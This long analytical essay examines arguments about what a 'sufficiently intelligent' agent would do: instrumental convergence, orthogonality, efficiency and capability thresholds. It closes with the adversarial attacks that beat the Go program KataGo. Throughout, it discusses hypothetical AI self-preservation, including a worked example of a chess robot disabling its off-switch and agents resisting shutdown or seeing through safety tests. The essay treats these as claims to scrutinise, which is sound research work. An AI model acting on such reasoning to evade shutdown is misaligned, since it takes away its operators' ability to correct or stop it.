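# Reasoning about what a sufficiently intelligent agent would do

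## The form of the argument and where it comes from

A limit argument infers what an agent will do from how capable it is, with little or no detail about how it works inside. Such arguments are common in writing about advanced artificial intelligence, partly because the systems in question do not exist yet and so cannot be examined. One frequent example is the claim that any sufficiently capable agent will try to acquire resources, whatever its purpose. Another is the objection that a superintelligence would see through a safety measure, such as testing it in a simulated world before its release. Optimists reason the same way when they expect a truly intelligent machine to be kind.

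The form these claims share is short:

1. The agent has a goal.
2. The agent is capable enough to find the actions that serve its goal and to carry them out.
3. Action X serves the goal better than any alternative open to the agent.
4. So the agent will do X.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2016) argues that an agent whose goal is to play good chess will play no chess once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew explains this to friends without trouble. The argument includes a goal and a comparison between staying on and being turned off, but it doesn't mention capability, and its conclusion uses "should" where the numbered form uses "will". Getting from "should" to "will" requires the capability premise, because a weak agent can have an excellent reason to do X and never notice it.

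The resource claim does not specify a goal, so the person making it has to show that acquiring resources serves nearly every goal. In the reply about tests, X is recognizing the test and behaving well while it lasts, and the goal has to be one that the testers would object to. The essay *Why We Need Friendly AI* makes a claim of this kind when it says that an AI "would correctly recognize" that humans do not want it to use their resources, and that humans therefore threaten its goals.

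### Goals, utility and capability

An agent is anything whose behavior people can usefully describe as choosing actions to bring something about, such as a person or a chess program. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, which sets out premise by premise the case that AI threatens human survival, gives a workable definition for its goal premise, under which a system is goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. The page also lists the objection that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Horses pursue things and are useful to people, but no horse directs everything it does toward one state of the universe. A system could be as goal-directed as a horse and satisfy the first premise only in a sense too weak to support the conclusion.

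A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. A utility function puts a number on each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an action could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

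Suppose a chess robot has one game to play tomorrow, with utility 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If it leaves its off-switch alone, there is a 10% chance that someone turns it off before the game, and it wins 80% of the games it plays, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it spends the evening disabling the switch, it is certain to play, but it has less time to prepare and wins only 78% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.78. An expected utility maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility, disables the switch. But if there is also a 15% chance that the operators notice the tampering and cancel the game, disabling the switch has an expected utility of only 0.85 × 0.78, or about 0.66, and the same maximizer leaves the switch alone. The robot's goal and skill are the same in both cases, and the only change is to the third premise, which is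 mostly about the world.

The robot in the example is an ideal agent, one that always makes the best possible choice, usually because the theorist assumes it has unlimited computation. The best-known case is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general reasoner. Every real agent is a bounded agent, with finite computation, time, memory and information. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's site, gives a common argument connecting the two. Each irrationality in a system is an opportunity for self-improvement, so a powerful enough system should come close to the best behavior its resources allow. This is also a limit argument, with "repair your own mistakes" as action X, so it cannot independently support the form.

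A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms every human in nearly every cognitive domain, but it is still a bounded agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, set out much of his thinking on a wiki called Arbital. Arbital's *Superintelligent* compares such an agent to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant jumpsuit to protect anyone. The wiki also sorts capability into grades, from worse than most humans up to optimal, and much depends on which grade an arguer has in mind.

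### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

People fall back on arguments of this form because the ordinary way of predicting something, working out each step it will take, fails for agents smarter than the predictor. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

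Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The proof is that anyone who could always predict where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The principle fails in tic-tac-toe because people already know the best play. A reader's comment on the page points out that somebody with enough paper could run Deep Blue's program by hand and get every move right, so the principle has to be about what people can foresee unaided in a realistic amount of time.

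Someone can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Garry Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster, given that the weak player would guess the same next move for both. He answered that the belief is a prediction that Kasparov will win. He compared it to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will get there.

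The Arbital page on Vinge has a sharper version of the argument. It compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imagined player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, but your forecast for the whole game is different. Deep Blue plays the move that its search scored highest, so if it plays one that looked poor to you, the move is probably better than it looked. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has randomly picked a bad one. It is therefore reasonable to infer that a player "must have found something" only if you already have evidence that it selects strong moves.

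Yudkowsky says his airport prediction works only if he knows that the friend wants him to make the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows enough about the city. These conditions correspond closely to the first two premises of the numbered form, with knowledge of the city counted as part of being capable enough. The airport is an easy case because the passenger knows the destination and people have long experience of friends and cars. A future AI system's goal may be unknown to everyone. Arbital addresses this problem with the example of an alien machine of unknown purpose. People who found one could still recognize metal pipes and superconducting cables as good ways of moving things and power, and could infer that a capable designer had built it for something. The resource claim depends on the general idea that some means are useful for almost any end.

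### The intentional stance

Predicting a system from its goals is older than the literature on AI risk. *Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. In the physical stance, a person traces the electrical events inside the computer. In the design stance, a person who knows the program assumes that each part does its job. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for either method, even for their own designers. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which a person works out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make that move.

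Dennett called predictions made by this method "very precarious". An opponent who uses it assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal. The predictions fail if the opponent is wrong about the machine's goals or information, is not good enough to find the best move, or faces a machine with a design flaw. *True Believers* (1981) explains that the stance can still succeed by making less specific predictions. Even when it cannot identify the exact move, it can narrow the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that have some merit. Similarly, it can support great confidence that a particular stock trader will not buy utilities today, even though it cannot predict the trader's every order.

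Two of Dennett's cautions apply to limit arguments. The first is that describing something as a rational agent is worthless if we already know what it will do and choose its desires to fit. One could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there, but everyone already knew it would stay put. A goal that somebody attributes to an AI system after seeing its behavior is open to the same objection. The second caution comes from Dennett's method, which starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as the system is seen to fall short. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so someone reasoning about one has no behavior on which to base revisions, and the word "superintelligence" can make revision seem unnecessary.

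Dennett also came near to one of the standard conclusions, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would try to preserve itself. He wrote that we cannot suppose creatures shaped by natural selection on another planet normally desire their own destruction. His reason was evolution, so later authors needed a different one for machines that were not bred to survive.

### From Good to Bostrom

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, records Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first derivation in something like the modern form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is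 one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He derived what the machine could do, but nothing about its goals. It would design better machines only if somebody, or the machine itself, wanted them. Good wrote that this would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop this proviso, though an extract on Gizmodo includes it. Good favored building such a machine early because he thought human survival depended on it.

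Omohundro (2008) introduced goals into the argument in *The basic AI drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their utility functions against modification, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Machines would tend to protect themselves because survival helps with whatever they are already trying to do, a reason that does not depend on evolution. His example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist shutdown and break into other machines to copy itself.

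*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), written for Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects to the chess example on the grounds that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so no amount of computing power would lead it to tactics outside the board. This seems right about an ordinary chess engine, and defenders of Omohundro's argument do not need to deny it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that an AI would resist somebody pressing its off-switch only if it knew that it was a computer with an off-switch and could plan backward from its goals across many domains. The objection therefore narrows the class of systems that the argument covers, but leaves open what happens when a system does plan about the world it runs in.

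The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguished two claims that earlier writing had conflated. He took intelligence to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so we cannot infer an agent's goals from its capability alone. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. People who repeat the claim often drop "many" and "likely", but "any capable agent acquires resources" is stronger than anything Bostrom stated. Following Vinge's distinction, he thought we could predict that such an agent would pursue the convergent goals, but he expected its particular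 actions to surprise us. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a much larger audience and concluded that humanity's fate could come to depend on such a machine as the gorillas' fate now depends on humans.

Yudkowsky's main addition was to argue that a superintelligence would make no error that humans could systematically predict. This gives the reply "it would see through that" its force. The online companion to his 2025 book with Nate Soares makes a more modest claim about capability, which is easier to accept. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* describes training an AI to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Whatever technology its builders used, almost any model that gets good at this will predict blue, grey or black, and none will predict plaid, because the sky determines the right answer. Goals have no such outside standard, or at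 least Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence does not supply one.

### Where the argument can fail

Taken in order, the weak points are these.

- The arguer may never say how much capability is "sufficient". If the word just means "enough for the conclusion to hold", no observation could count against the claim.
- The conclusion may need a higher grade of capability than the arguer has supposed. A system can beat every human at most tasks and still make mistakes that people see coming.
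- More intelligence may not turn an agent into a consistent maximizer of anything, in which case the goal premise holds only in the weak sense in which it holds for horses.
- Action X may not be the best way to the goal, as when the chess robot's operators are watching the switch.
- The agent may lack something that better thinking cannot supply, such as data nobody has collected, or time.
- A result that someone has proved for an ideal agent with unlimited computation may not hold, even roughly, for any finite one.
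- A general tendency may not settle the particular case. That an agent detects most tests does not show that it detects this one, and the same goes for hopeful predictions of kindness.
- The AI systems that people actually build may sit below the threshold, or above it in some domains and below it in others.

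## What the word "sufficiently" commits the argument to

When mathematicians write "for sufficiently large n", they mean something exact. The statement that n² is greater than 1,000 × n for sufficiently large n means that there is a number, in this case 1,000, above which n² is always the greater of the two. Somebody can prove such a statement without knowing what the number is. Read in the same way, "any sufficiently capable agent does B" becomes:

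There is a level of capability c* such that every agent with capability above c* does B.

The level c* is the capability threshold. This is a strong claim once somebody has fixed c*, because "every" means that a single exception above that level is enough to refute them. But "there is" allows c* to be anywhere, so the claim is weak if nobody fixes it.

Even if every design of agent does B once it is capable enough, there may be no single level of capability above which they all do. Suppose there are infinitely many possible designs, and design number 1 starts doing B at level 1, design number 2 at level 2, and so on. If you propose 100 as the threshold, an agent of design 500 running at level 400 is far above it and still doesn't do B. To predict what an agent of unknown design will do, you need one level that covers every design.

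### Infinite capability, trends and present systems

The quantified claim is about agents with a finite amount of capability, so it leaves open what an agent with unlimited capability would do. Suppose a program calculates the square root of 2, adding one correct digit with every step. Its answer is slightly wrong however long it runs, but an ideal agent with unlimited steps would give the exact answer. A property can therefore hold for every finite agent and fail for the ideal one, or the reverse. In this example the error shrinks smoothly to zero, so the jump from slightly wrong to exact matters little. When the quantity people care about also jumps, mathematicians call the limit singular. In either case, a theorem about an ideal agent such as AIXI does not by itself establish a threshold for any agent that could exist.

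The claim also doesn't imply that B becomes more common as capability grows. Suppose c* is 8, and agents at capability levels 1 to 3 all do B by accident, those at levels 4 to 8 never do it, and those at levels 9 and 10 always do. The quantified claim is true, but a researcher who tested the weaker agents in order would have seen B disappear. A trend doesn't imply a threshold either. If the share of agents that do B at level c is 1 − 1/c, it is 90% at level 10 and 99% at level 100, but there are exceptions at every level. Bostrom's wording, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the convergent goals, is closer to this kind of claim. Even without a threshold, 99% may be enough to worry someone deciding whether to switch on a particular system.

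Finally, the claim doesn't imply that the systems people are now building are above c*. The threshold could be 1,000 when the best existing system is at 40. It could even be higher than physics allows. In that case, "every agent above c* does B" would be true only because there are no agents above c*, and "every agent above c* refuses to do B" would be true for the same reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a similar example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He imagines a table that lists every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits, together with the reply that a given person would make next. A program that looked up its replies in the table would converse just like that person. A sufficiently large table can therefore pass for a human, but it would not fit inside the observable universe.

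### How large the threshold is

Computer scientists often make claims of this form, because they compare methods by how the number of steps grows with the problem size n and ignore constant multipliers. By that standard, a method that takes 1,000,000 × n steps beats one that takes n² steps. But at n = 1,000, the first method needs a billion steps and the second needs a million, so the first is a thousand times slower. At n = 1,000,000 both need a trillion steps, and at n = 10,000,000 the first is ten times faster. Someone whose problems never exceed a few thousand items should use the n² method.

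Aaronson mentions a more extreme pair, methods that take n^10000 and 1.00000001^n steps on a problem of size n. Theorists generally count a method as efficient if its number of steps grows like a fixed power of n, and as inefficient if it grows exponentially, so the first is efficient and the second is not. But the efficient method needs a number of steps with more than 3,000 digits for a problem of size 2, while the inefficient one can solve a problem of size 4 billion in under 10^18 steps. The efficient method needs fewer steps only when n exceeds roughly 31 trillion, and at that size neither could ever finish.

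Something similar happens with a real result about multiplication. The method children learn takes about n² steps for two numbers that are each n bits long. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method takes about n × log n steps. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) gives a method that achieves this. It breaks a long multiplication into many shorter ones, but in the proof it does so only when the numbers are at least 2^(1729^12) bits long. The exponent is about 7 × 10^38, so writing down that length would take about 2 × 10^38 decimal digits. By comparison, Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10^122 bits, a figure with only 123 digits.

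For shorter numbers, their procedure uses any ordinary method, such as the one taught in school. The bound still holds for these numbers because they choose a constant large enough to cover the worst case. Harvey and van der Hoeven write that they did not try to keep the constants small or to produce a practical algorithm. They also sketch changes that would replace 1729 with 9. If the formula for the starting length stayed the same, that length would fall to 2^(282 billion) bits, which is still far out of reach. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the method is faster only for extremely large numbers but has vast theoretical implications.

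The figure in the proof is the length at which the proof starts to work, and a more careful version might overtake the older methods at much shorter lengths. Similarly, the level of intelligence at which an argument can show that agents do B may be far above the level at which they start doing it. An argument that assumes a superintelligence therefore doesn't show that weaker systems won't do B.

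Aaronson considers the objection that results about growth may have no bearing on problems of realistic size. Computer scientists have proved that perfect play on an n × n chessboard takes exponentially many steps. But on the ordinary 8 × 8 board it takes a fixed number, around 10^60, so strictly speaking the theorem does not explain why people who know the rules can't play perfectly. He concedes that a claim about growth need not imply anything about, say, n = 10,000, and that no finite amount of data could confirm or refute it. He replies that absurdly large constants turn out to be rare, so people can usually treat such claims as "having explanatory force until proven otherwise". A second algorithm that Schönhage and Strassen published in 1971 is consistent with this. According to Harvey and van der Hoeven, it is probably the most widely used method for multiplying large integers, and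 the major computer algebra systems rely on it.

This reply depends on experience. Programmers have run a great many algorithms and know roughly how large the constants tend to be. Nobody has watched a range of agents far above human level, so someone making a limit argument needs another reason to think that c* is modest. One such reason is that Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument that a chess-playing machine should try to stay switched on, which suggests that noticing the argument doesn't take a superintelligence. Acting on it successfully, against operators who object, presumably takes more intelligence. Proposals that tie c* to a level of real AI systems are attempts to give it a value.

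### True by definition

Suppose somebody claims that any sufficiently intelligent machine will resist being switched off, and an engineer then switches off a very capable machine without trouble. If the reply is that this machine wasn't intelligent enough, the same reply can be given for the next machine that shuts down quietly. No finite number of such cases can refute the bare claim that a threshold exists, because the threshold could be higher than the level of every machine observed so far. Optimists can protect their claim in the same way by saying that a cruel machine was not truly intelligent. In the extreme case, "sufficiently intelligent" just means "intelligent enough to behave as predicted", so the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

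Programmers ran into this problem with the "sufficiently smart compiler". A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and a good one also makes the program faster. Defenders of a slow programming language would argue that a sufficiently smart compiler could make it fast. The game developer James Hague described such a compiler as "a fictional entity used to support arguments" in his blog post *On Being Sufficiently Smart* (2009). In his standard example, the language is slower than C because it stores numbers indirectly and has to clean up memory as it runs. The imagined compiler keeps the numbers in the processor's registers and works out memory use in advance.

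Hague also objects that the compiler would have to be perfect as well as smart. Suppose it replaces n² methods in your code with methods whose steps grow only in proportion to n. Some problems have no such method, so it will leave some parts of the code unchanged, and you will have a slow program without knowing which parts those are. He thought the Glasgow Haskell Compiler was the closest thing to a sufficiently smart compiler he had seen. It usually removes certain kinds of wasted work, but programmers still have to worry about the cases where it doesn't. Laurence Tratt's *What challenges and trade-offs do optimising compilers face?* reports a related complaint about real compilers from the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who argued that most parts of most programs are not worth speeding up, and that people outclass the compiler in the parts where speed matters most.

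Still, the argument about compilers is not always empty. Hague's example specifies the rewrites the compiler would need to make, so anyone can check whether an existing compiler makes them. A claim about agents can likewise avoid being empty if it states which abilities suffice and what would count against it.

Arbital does this for some conclusions and not for others. It treats "advanced" as a deliberate placeholder, and it describes sufficiently advanced AI partly as AI potent enough for the safety methods for advanced agents to be relevant. That circularity is harmless in the name of a field of study, but it makes the description unusable as a premise. For resistance to an off-switch, Arbital names the two abilities mentioned earlier, knowledge of one's own situation and planning across many domains. Researchers can test for both without waiting to see whether the system resists. They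 can ask it what would happen to its task if it were turned off, and set it problems whose solutions combine several fields. Evidence against the claim would be a system that passes both tests, has a goal that the shutdown would defeat and an easy way to prevent the shutdown, and still lets the operators switch it off.

A critic can answer that the definition of planning makes the argument circular again. If a system counts as planning across all domains only when it always takes the action that best serves its goal, then a system that permits a shutdown harmful to that goal doesn't count, and the claim is true by definition. Defenders can accept this, since every theorem follows from its conditions and is useful whenever something meets them. But they then need evidence that a real system meets the conditions, and that evidence can't be that the system does B. They may also respond to a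 counterexample by adding a condition, for instance that the system must not care about obeying its operators. That is legitimate, but the claim then covers fewer agents.

### More than one scale, more than one change

The quantified claim treats capability as a single number, but a single number probably can't capture it. Arbital's list includes abilities as different as knowing that one runs on a computer, modeling human psychology and designing proteins. Arbital also compares narrow AI systems to a bee, which can build a hive, and a beaver, which can build a dam. Neither can learn from the other's work, and it would be odd to rank them on a single scale of capability.

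Combining several abilities into one score can raise the threshold an argument needs. Suppose an agent resists shutdown if and only if it scores at least 5 out of 10 in both planning and knowledge of its own situation. An agent that scores 5 in both resists, but one that scores 9 in planning and 3 in self-knowledge doesn't, even though its average is higher. To guarantee resistance, an arguer who uses the average has to set the threshold at 7.5, because an agent with 10 in planning and slightly less than 5 in self-knowledge still doesn't resist. If planning scores have no maximum, no average is high enough. The arguer can avoid this by stating a separate threshold for each ability.

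Even then the claim assumes that behavior eventually settles. The chess robot from the earlier example leaves its off-switch alone if it doesn't know the switch exists. With a little more knowledge, it disables the switch so that it can play its game. If it can also foresee that its operators will notice and cancel the game, it leaves the switch alone again. If it is good enough to tamper without anyone noticing, it disables the switch. Testers who saw only the robot that foresees the cancellation would conclude that more capable robots are safer.

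Aaronson describes an example from game theory in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of a fixed number of rounds. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Perfect reasoners who know the number of rounds will defect in the last one, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They will therefore also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. Over 100 rounds they end up with 100 points each, when cooperation would have given them 300. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation becomes stable if both players have too little memory to count the rounds. With the smallest possible memory it fails again, because a player who can only repeat one move can't punish a defector. Cooperation is therefore stable only for players with an intermediate amount of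 memory. The upper limit depends on the length of the game, so the threshold is not a property of the player alone.

Defenders can accept all of these reversals, because their claim only requires that there be a last one. But it is difficult to show that a given change is the last. Observations of weaker agents can't show it, so defenders need an argument that no further consideration could reverse the agent's choice. A commenter on Arbital's page raised a related practical worry. Yudkowsky seemed to the commenter to switch between extremely powerful agents and intermediate ones, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter asked for control methods that work over a wide range of capability. If behavior can change several times as capability increases, people who build successively more capable systems will have to deal with each stage as they reach it.

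## Better than humans, efficient, or optimal: how much capability the premise assumes

A premise about capability usually compares the agent with people, so it matters how far ahead of people the arguer assumes it is. Arbital ranks such comparisons in levels. Each level describes performance within one domain, such as chess, and supports different predictions.

| Level | Meaning | Example | What to expect |
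|---|---|---|---|
| Par-human | Wins some contests with people and loses others | A home computer playing chess against a strong amateur in 1991 | People can't count on winning |
| Superhuman | Beats the best people | Chess programs by 2006 | It wins, though some of its moves may be bad |
| Efficient | Makes no mistake that people can systematically predict | Chess programs by about 2016, arguably | It finds every opportunity that people can find |
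| Strongly superhuman | Beats the best people by a wide margin | Go programs from 2017 | It may win even from a much worse starting position |
| Optimal | Nobody could do better | Checkers programs since 2007 | Nothing stronger can exist in that domain |

The date when chess programs became efficient comes from contests between programs and teams of a person and a program. By about 2016 the teams were starting to lose, which suggests that human advice no longer improved on the program's own choices. In Go, masters had thought they were one or two stones weaker than a perfect player, where a stone is roughly an extra move for the weaker side at the start. After playing AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, they thought the gap was more like three or four stones.

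The levels don't always come in this order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an optimal player isn't superhuman. An agent can also be strongly superhuman on average without being efficient. Suppose that in every situation the best plan people can think of is worth 50 points and a perfect plan is worth 100. Agent A always finds a plan worth 60. Agent B finds one worth 90 in 95% of situations, but in the other 5%, which people can recognize, it chooses a plan worth 20. B averages 86.5 points and A only 60, but only A is efficient, because people can find better plans than B's in that 5%.

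### Efficiency

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky divides efficiency into two parts. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you have no good reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because the agent could use the same reasoning to adjust its estimate. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

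He compares the epistemic part to the market for shares in large companies. If your uncle says he can reliably predict 10% monthly changes in these share prices, you should doubt him, because other investors would already have traded on anything he knows. The market can still be badly wrong, and prices sometimes fall sharply, but people can't reliably predict when.

The analogy doesn't extend to the instrumental part, because share prices don't choose actions. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a nuclear plant at least as good as any human proposal. Companies do choose actions, but Yudkowsky points out that their share prices often rise as soon as they dismiss a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake. The error lasted for years because investors had no way to profit by correcting it. He concludes that companies are not superintelligences.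 The example also suggests that efficiency depends on something that removes errors once somebody can see them. Traders do this in a share market, but an AI system would need something else to do it.

Instrumental efficiency supports a common reply in arguments about AI. Someone might claim that a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, would follow plan X, which yields a million paperclips. If you can think of a plan Y that yields two million, you can reply that the AI would not follow X. This doesn't mean that it will follow Y, since there may be a plan Z that is better than both. If it follows X after all, you should conclude, as with Deep Blue's odd-looking moves, that you misjudged one of the plans.

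This reply assumes much less than perfection, since the agent only has to do as well as the plans people can think of. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*. He imagines a machine that checks the future result of each possible output and gives the one that leads to the most paperclips. It could break a 4,096-bit encryption key immediately, because one of its possible outputs is the key. An efficient agent might never break it, but people wouldn't know a better way to do it either.

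He uses the metaphor to correct the idea that you could talk the paperclip maximizer into trading with people. Picturing a mind makes you think about how to persuade it, while picturing the time machine makes you ask whether trade leads to more paperclips. The same question applies to pessimistic claims. If somebody says that the AI would attack at once, but people can see that waiting would serve its goal better, then assuming the AI is efficient gives us a reason to doubt the claim.

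Like the airport prediction, the reply depends on knowing what the agent wants. Keeping an old factory open may look inefficient to someone who assumes that the company cares only about profit, but it may be the best plan if the owners also care about the town. If nobody knows an AI system's goal, people can't tell whether a strange action is a mistake, so they can't apply the test.

### Whether a superintelligence must be efficient

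A commenter on Arbital's page offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. It has two assumptions:

1. The AI does not knowingly keep a bias. If it finds one, it corrects it.
2. Predicting the errors that remain in one's own estimates is a task, and a superintelligence is by definition better than people at every task.

Suppose people could predict an error in the AI's estimates. By the second assumption the AI could predict it too, and by the first it would already have corrected it. So there is no such error. (The last line of the comment states the conclusion backwards, but this is clearly what the commenter meant.)

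The weak step is the second assumption. If one auditor finds 95 of the 100 errors in a set of accounts and another finds 60, the first is much better at the task, but the second may still have found some of the five that the first missed. Similarly, a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting errors and still miss some that they catch. You can repair the proof by treating each kind of error as a separate task and requiring the superintelligence to outperform people at every one. But that requirement is already very close to the definition of efficiency, so the repaired proof mostly restates its premise. And if a superintelligence only has to outperform people in *nearly* every domain, spotting its own mistakes could be one of the exceptions.

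The first assumption may also fail, because an agent looks for its biases with the same machinery that produced them, and a flaw in that machinery may affect the search. The agent may also find a small bias and leave it alone because correcting it would take more time than it is worth. Defenders can say that leaving such a bias is not a real error, since the agent is spending its time well.

A more modest argument seems stronger to me than the proof, because it doesn't need the AI to be better than people at everything. An agent that can understand what people say and learn properly from it can adopt any correction they state publicly, so people would keep an advantage only in what they hadn't said. This argument doesn't cover agents that can't take advice, such as a program that only plays a game.

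### How much the conclusions need

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. People usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. He thought that when a system becomes smarter in every way, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind, only that it becomes harder for people to contribute anything useful. He concluded that this kind of superintelligence is sufficient for many interesting phenomena, but almost none require it. He even thought assuming it makes the safety problem easier, and he was willing to start from an AI that is efficient relative to an average college graduate.

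Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough cognitive power, and that assuming it gives a compact answer to people who say an AI would follow some plan when they could think of a better one themselves. But he granted that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

The chess robot can think of disabling its off-switch even if it is well short of efficient. The conclusion that its operators have no plan that would work against it requires a claim about every plan they might think of, and the claim that a capable agent spots any trick is just as broad.

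Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim in his reply, that an AI that isn't efficient at chess can't play superhuman chess. This is hard to reconcile with his own page, where he says chess programs far better than any person still make moves that people can reasonably suspect are mistakes. Researchers have since tested the same question in Go.

### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. "Visits" measure the amount of search per move. With KataGo's 2023 networks, about 64 visits were enough for superhuman play.

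Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look inside it. The first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer matter, this version lost all 1,000 games.

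The researchers then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. For most of each game, KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and it often corrected that estimate only one move before the capture.

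The attacker is a poor Go player, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang, who describes himself as a novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games reported on *Human games*, a page of the project's website.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues report that he also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people repeated the attack on several other Go programs.

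KataGo was therefore superhuman without being efficient in either sense. People could predict the direction in which its estimates were wrong, and people who looked at the ring could see a better move than the one it played. But nobody seems to have exploited the weakness between KataGo's release in 2019 and the attack, although many professionals used the program. If people haven't found a predictable mistake, that is only weak evidence that there is none, especially if nobody has used a machine to search for one.

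### How far defenses helped

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches.

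| Defense | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers trained a different attacker for each row, with different amounts of computation, so the rows don't rank the defenses precisely. More search helped KataGo in some cases. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that employed several of the researchers, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. One new attacker wins without using a ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search. *Adversarial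 policies in Go*, another page of the project's website, shows that Pelrine reproduced this attack by hand too.

Each defended program learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding one. But a new attacker could usually win with a slightly different ring. People barely notice these differences, and a novice can learn to defend against the whole class of attacks from a simple explanation. KataGo did not learn this general defense even after many corrections.

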